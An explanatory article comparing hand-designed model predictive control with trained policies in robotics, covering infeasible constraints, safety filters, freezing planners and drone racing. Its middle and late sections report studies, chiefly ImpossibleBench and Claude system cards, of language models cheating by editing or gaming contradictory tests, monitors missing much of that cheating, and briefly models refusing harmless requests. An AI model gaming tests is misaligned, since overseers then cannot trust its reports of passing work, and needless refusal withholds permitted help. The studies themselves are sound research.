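$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\;\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\ell(x_i,u_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_{i+1}=f(x_i,u_i),\quad h_k(x_i,u_i)\le 0\;\text{ for every } i \text{ and } k$$

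Here $x_i$ is the predicted state $i$ steps from now, $u_i$ is the planned action, $f$ is the model, $\ell$ is a quantity to minimize, such as energy use, and each $h_k$ is a constraint. The machine carries out only the first planned action. The program then measures the new state and plans again.

Training optimises a policy before deployment. After that, the policy only maps each observation to an action, so it has no step that could detect when every plan is unacceptable.

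### Finding out that no action is acceptable

Suppose the delivery robot uses MPC and is driving down a corridor at 2 metres per second when a person steps out 1.2 metres ahead. It has four constraints:

- keep at least 0.5 metres from people
- brake at no more than 2 metres per second squared, so that parcels do not topple
- keep at least 0.3 metres from the walls
- stay within the motor's power limit

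The robot would have to brake at about 2.9 metres per second squared to stop in the 0.7 metres available. Swerving round the person would take it too close to a wall. No plan meets all four constraints, so the solver (the program that searches for a plan) reports that the problem is infeasible.

Many solvers can also identify which constraints conflict. A simple method removes one constraint at a time and solves again, leaving the constraint out if the problem is still infeasible and putting it back if a plan now exists. The problem is still infeasible without the power limit, so that limit stays out. Removing any one of the other three allows a plan. Without the limit on distance from people, for example, the robot can brake gently and stop 0.2 metres from the person. The method returns those three constraints, which conflict as a group although any two of them are compatible. Engineers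 call such a group an irreducible infeasible set. A problem can contain several, and each search finds only one.

A trained policy in the same corridor outputs a braking force and a steering angle, as it does when the corridor is empty. The robot may stop too close to the person or scrape the wall, and nobody finds out that the limits were incompatible.

Model predictive control (MPC) does not always give a useful warning either. If it looks only a few steps ahead, as in the braking study by Yang and colleagues, its plans may show no violation until a crash is unavoidable. Engineers also often replace constraints with penalties so that the solver always returns an action. Such a controller then makes compromises without reporting them, as a neural network does. And if the model is complicated, a solver may report failure even though an acceptable plan exists.

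### Adding a rule without disturbing the rest

Kim and colleagues describe the usual hand-designed controller for a walking robot as two modules. One plans the paths of the body and feet, and the other calculates the motor torques needed to follow those paths. An engineer can change and test each module separately.

In *MOBIUS*, Schperberg, Tanaka and colleagues (2025) added a safety module, called a reference governor, to a 10-kilogram robot that walks, crawls, rolls and climbs. The robot's existing controller for gripping force had no formal safety guarantee, so they put the governor in front of it. They first simulated many combinations of position, speed, force and target, and stored those that stayed within the limits. When the robot receives a target that would break a limit, the governor replaces it with the nearest stored one. The governor changes only the controller's input, so engineers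 can switch it off or test it by itself.

A neural network has no such separation, because the same parameters affect its behaviour in many situations. If the delivery robot is trained to slow down on wet floors but recognises them by their shine, it may also slow down on polished dry ones. The refusal training had a larger side effect of this kind when it made a reasoning model much worse at mathematics.

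However, using modules does not make every change safe. In the corridor example, the rule about walls would pass any test by itself, but combined with the other two constraints it leaves the robot without a plan. An engineer who adds a rule to one module may still have to test the whole system.

Learning can also be fairly local if the designer restricts what the network controls. In *Learning Structured Locomotion References for Optimization-Based Whole-Body Control*, Banuş, Saranlı and Ankaralı (2026) started with a hand-designed controller that could make a four-legged robot trot without learning. They trained a network to adjust only the controller's instructions, such as where to place the feet and when to step. In simulated tests with various disturbances, the robot stayed up 77% of the time with the network and 50% without it. By training versions that each lacked one type of adjustment,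 they found that foot placement contributed most. It would be hard to trace an improvement so precisely in a network that controlled every motor directly.

According to *Parkour in the Wild* (2025), combinations of model predictive control (MPC) and reinforcement learning keep the limiting assumptions of MPC and still require the extensive tuning that reinforcement learning needs.

### Tests with no honest solution

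Trained policies often fail while scoring acceptably on the metric the designer monitors. A video game character satisfied all five of its constraints by not attempting its task, and a cleaning robot kept its sensor from detecting dirt by covering the dirt with a rug. An average can also stay within its limit despite individual failures, such as the few extremely long answers that appeared during GRPO training.

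Programming tasks provide a direct way to test what a language model does when it cannot meet every requirement. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, took tasks from two public sets, LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench, and changed the tests so that they contradicted the written instructions. They did this in two ways:

- In the one-off version, they changed the expected answer in one test. If a correct program should return 2, for example, the test might demand 3.
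- In the conflicting version, they kept the original test and added another that demanded a different answer to the same input.

Each version had 103 LiveCodeBench tasks and 349 SWE-bench tasks. Another language model wrote the changes to the tests. For SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues kept only tasks where both the known correct solution and an unchanged program failed the new tests. They told the models to follow the written instructions, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. A model that passed had therefore broken the instructions, which they counted as cheating.

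GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. SWE-bench tasks involve many files, while most LiveCodeBench tasks require a single function. Stricter instructions greatly reduced cheating on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. GPT-5 and o3 each cheated more than 85% of the time under looser instructions, but GPT-5 cheated 1% of the time and o3 33% under the strictest ones.

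ImpossibleBench tested models that were already trained, so its results show how they respond to contradictory requests in use, not what happens when training requirements conflict. Rewarding models for passing tests during training could plausibly teach this behaviour, but ImpossibleBench does not test the cause.

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, runs its own impossible tasks and publishes the results in system cards, the reports that accompany its models. The table gives the cheating rates for three models from 2026. The figures for Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 come from *Reward Hacking*, a page of third-party notes on the Mythos Preview card, and those for Claude Opus 4.7 from the website All Things How:

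| Model | Coding | Coding, told not to cheat | Computer use | Computer use, told not to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% | – | – |
| Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% | 13.3% | 3.8% |

Telling models not to cheat reduced cheating in most cases, but Opus 4.6 cheated more often on computer-use tasks when given this instruction. Every coding rate is a multiple of 2.5%, so the test may have had as few as 40 attempts, in which case the difference between 12.5% and 20% would be three attempts. The cards may also contain errors. In September 2025, Anthropic (2025) corrected the impossible-task figures in its card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

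### The freezing robot

A hand-designed planner can also end up doing nothing. Suppose the delivery robot meets two people walking towards it side by side in a corridor 4 metres wide, one of them 1 metre from the left wall and the other 1 metre from the right. Its planner treats each person as blocking 0.8 metres of the width, including a safety margin, and allows for sideways drift of up to 0.4 metres per second in either direction. After $t$ seconds, the blocked zone around each person is $0.8+0.8t$ metres wide, so the two zones cover the whole corridor after 1.5 seconds. If the people are still more than 1.5 seconds away, the planner classifies every path past them as unsafe, and the robot stops.

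Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. In this example, the planner wrongly assumes that people will walk the same way whatever the robot does, when most people make room for a robot coming towards them. Better sensors would not necessarily solve this. More people or larger margins make freezing more likely, so the planner is over-specified even though it was not trained. Stopping may also be unsafe, for instance if the robot blocks a fire door.

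A frozen robot looks much like the idle video game character or a language model that refuses harmless requests, but the cause of its failure is easier to find. The planner's records show that it rejected every path and which predicted movements blocked each one, so an engineer can see that the predictions were too pessimistic. An idle network has no such record, so the engineer has to experiment with the training to find the cause.

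### Drone racing and walking robots

Song, Romero and colleagues (2023), in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, compared a learned policy with two MPC methods on a drone that had to fly through a series of gates as fast as possible. The first method, trajectory tracking, calculated the fastest route in advance, which took hours, and then followed it. The second, contouring control, chose its speed during the flight while staying near a simpler route. All three relied on the same basic model of the drone. Song and colleagues then tested them on that model, on a more realistic simulation and on a real drone:

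| Test | Trajectory tracking: lap time, success | Contouring control: lap time, success | Learned policy: lap time, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic simulation | –, 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | –, 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

The model predictive control (MPC) methods were slightly faster than the learned policy when their model was exactly right, but far less reliable even then. To find out why, Song and colleagues trained another policy to follow the same route as the tracking controller, using the same measure of error. It followed the route less accurately than MPC did, and both failed in the realistic simulation, where a policy rewarded for progress through the gates succeeded. They conclude that reinforcement learning did better because it had a better objective, not because it was better at optimising.

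The hand-designed system was over-specified. The race required the drone to pass the gates quickly, but its designers also made it follow a particular route to keep the calculation manageable. The fastest route uses all the available thrust, so the drone had none left to correct errors. When earlier researchers planned the route with less thrust than the drone could deliver, the drone finished every time, in 6.12 seconds. Someone who cared more about finishing than about speed might prefer that to a learned policy that failed in 15% of real flights.

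The case for learned controllers in racing has since grown stronger. *Race to Recovery* (2026) calls reinforcement learning the strongest demonstrated approach to driving and flying at the limits of control.

The evidence from walking robots is more mixed. In simulation, *Learning a Vision-Based Footstep Planner for Hierarchical Walking Control* (2025) counted collisions of more than 1,000 newtons between a robot's feet and the stairs. MPC averaged 0.48 per run, and two learned planners averaged 0.15 and 0.11. *Learning Natural and Robust Hexapod Locomotion over Complex Terrains via Motion Priors* (2025) subjected a simulated six-legged robot to sudden changes in velocity, and the learned controller it proposes withstood larger changes than MPC did.

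Missing information explains some of these failures. *Efficiently Learning Robust Torque-based Locomotion Through Reinforcement with Model-Based Supervision* (2026) randomly varied a simulated robot's physical properties. A hand-designed controller failed its tasks when it was not given the new values. With the true values, the same controller worked well enough to teach a learned policy.

In other comparisons, learned policies had less of an advantage or none. In *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026), a learned policy followed speed commands about as well as the controller from the robot's manufacturer, Unitree. Unitree's controller let the feet slip when the commands changed quickly, so the researchers had to reduce the speeds. *Benchmarking Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning Based Control for Legged Robot* (Akki and Chen, 2025) compared the two approaches on a simulated Unitree Go1,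 a small four-legged robot. Model predictive control recovered better from severe disturbances, and the learned policy did worse on terrain it had not trained on.

Hand-designed controllers are also still improving. *Whole-Body Model-Predictive Control of Legged Robots with MuJoCo* (Zhang, Howell and colleagues, 2025) shows a simple form of model-predictive control working on real four-legged robots and a full-sized humanoid. Users could adjust the robot's behaviour while it was moving, which is possible with a trained network only if its designer planned for it.

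In several of these studies, the researchers were testing their own learned controller, so they had less reason to tune the MPC version carefully. The choice may also depend on the task, even for the same robot. Schperberg and colleagues used reinforcement learning for walking on two legs because their robot's heavy forearms made its movements hard to model. For crawling, which is stable anyway, they mainly used a hand-designed controller.

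### Safety filters and their own conflicts

A designer can keep a learned policy and check each of its actions with a hand-designed safety filter. One common kind uses control barrier functions. For each safety requirement, the designer writes a function $h_k(x)$ that is positive while the system is safe and zero at the limit, such as the distance to a wall. The filter then makes the smallest possible change to the policy's action $\pi(x)$:

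$$u^{*}=\arg\min_{u}\;\lVert u-\pi(x)\rVert^{2}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h_k(x,u)\ge-\alpha\,h_k(x)\;\text{ for every }k$$

Here $\dot h_k$ is the rate at which $h_k$ changes, and the constant $\alpha$ sets how quickly the system may approach a limit. The closer it gets, the more slowly it may approach.

Suppose the delivery robot is $x$ metres from a wall and drives towards it at speed $u$, with $\alpha=1$ per second. The constraint becomes $u\le x$. If the policy requests 1.5 metres per second when the wall is 2 metres away, the filter does not change the action. When the wall is 0.5 metres away, the filter cuts the speed to 0.5 metres per second.

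Now a cleaning cart rolls up behind the robot at 1 metre per second, with a gap of $y$ metres between them. Applying the same rule to this gap gives $u\ge 1-y$. With the wall 0.5 metres ahead and the cart 0.2 metres behind, the robot must drive at 0.5 metres per second or less to avoid breaking the rule for the wall, and at 0.8 or more to avoid breaking it for the cart, so no speed satisfies both constraints.

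A suitable speed exists only while $x+y\ge1$. If the robot's top speed is 0.6 metres per second, the cart must also be at least 0.4 metres away. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) describes this problem in general terms. Several requirements can place conflicting limits on the same control, and when the motors' limits are added, the filter may have a solution in only some states.

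When the constraints conflict, the filter's solver reports that there is no solution, but the robot still has to act. If it stops, the cart hits it. If the filter relaxes both constraints equally, the robot drives at 0.65 metres per second and approaches the wall faster than it should. The designer can also rank the constraints or set a different penalty for breaking each one. Training involves the same choices, but here a program has to make them in a fraction of a second.

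The filter gives only about one second of warning in this example. The space between the wall and the cart shrinks by 1 metre per second whatever the robot's speed, so the robot needed to leave by a side door before the conflict arose. A filter that checks only the current action cannot plan such an escape.

Researchers therefore look for conditions under which the constraints never conflict. Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames (2025), in *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems*, test for conflicts by weighting the constraints, much like the certificates of infeasibility used earlier. In the corridor, adding the two constraints with equal weights cancels the speed and leaves $x+y-1$, so the constraints conflict whenever this is negative. Cohen and colleagues prove that no conflict arises if every constraint is an upper or lower limit on a quantity and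 the controls can adjust each quantity independently. The trapped robot does not meet this condition because it has only one speed to control two distances. The proof also ignores limits on the controls, so it does not fully cover a real motor.

Mousavi, Tan and Ames (2026), in *From Vertices to Convex Hulls*, check whether the constraints are compatible at the corners of a region of states. Under certain mathematical assumptions, their certificates extend this result to every state in between. An engineer can therefore identify, before the robot is in use, a region in which the filter will always have a solution.

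Even a filter with compatible constraints can make a working policy useless. If the robot's destination is behind the wall and the policy keeps commanding forward motion, the filter lets the robot creep up to the wall, where it freezes without breaking any constraint. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses such unwanted resting points, as well as filtered systems that circle forever or drift away without limit.

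### Learning or missing instruments

Some differences between learned and hand-designed systems would shrink if engineers gave learned policies better ways to report problems. Zhong and colleagues tested this by letting models end a run immediately by flagging the task as faulty. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. The models had not been retrained, so much of their cheating depended on how the task was set up. The standard instructions had already told them to stop if a test was wrong, but the surrounding program kept reporting failed tests and prompting them to try again.

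The option to report a conflict had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1, so it helps only if the model uses it. Outside monitoring was only a partial substitute. When Zhong and colleagues had two Claude models look for cheating in the records of each run, the models caught 86% to 89% of it on LiveCodeBench but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench.

Robots could have a similar alarm. Many constrained training methods already use a network that predicts each future cost. Engineers could keep this network after training and have it alert someone when a predicted cost exceeds its limit. The alarm would be least reliable in unfamiliar situations, where the policy is also most likely to fail. But MPC has a related weakness, because its reports are only as accurate as its model.

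Rare but severe violations come mostly from limiting an average instead of each step. Limits in reinforcement learning usually apply to an average, while model predictive control (MPC) usually applies its constraints at every predicted step. Adding a safety filter to a learned policy limits every action, and MPC with only an average limit would also allow occasional severe violations.

Side effects from shared parameters are harder to separate from learning itself. Repeating old tests after each round of training can reveal that a new objective has damaged an existing skill, but it does not prevent the damage and covers only the skills somebody thought to test. The learned policy in Akki and Chen's comparison had trouble on new terrain for a similar reason, since a network's behaviour depends on the situations it trained on. An alarm might alert the operator that the robot was on unfamiliar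 ground, but the robot would still need a controller that could walk there.
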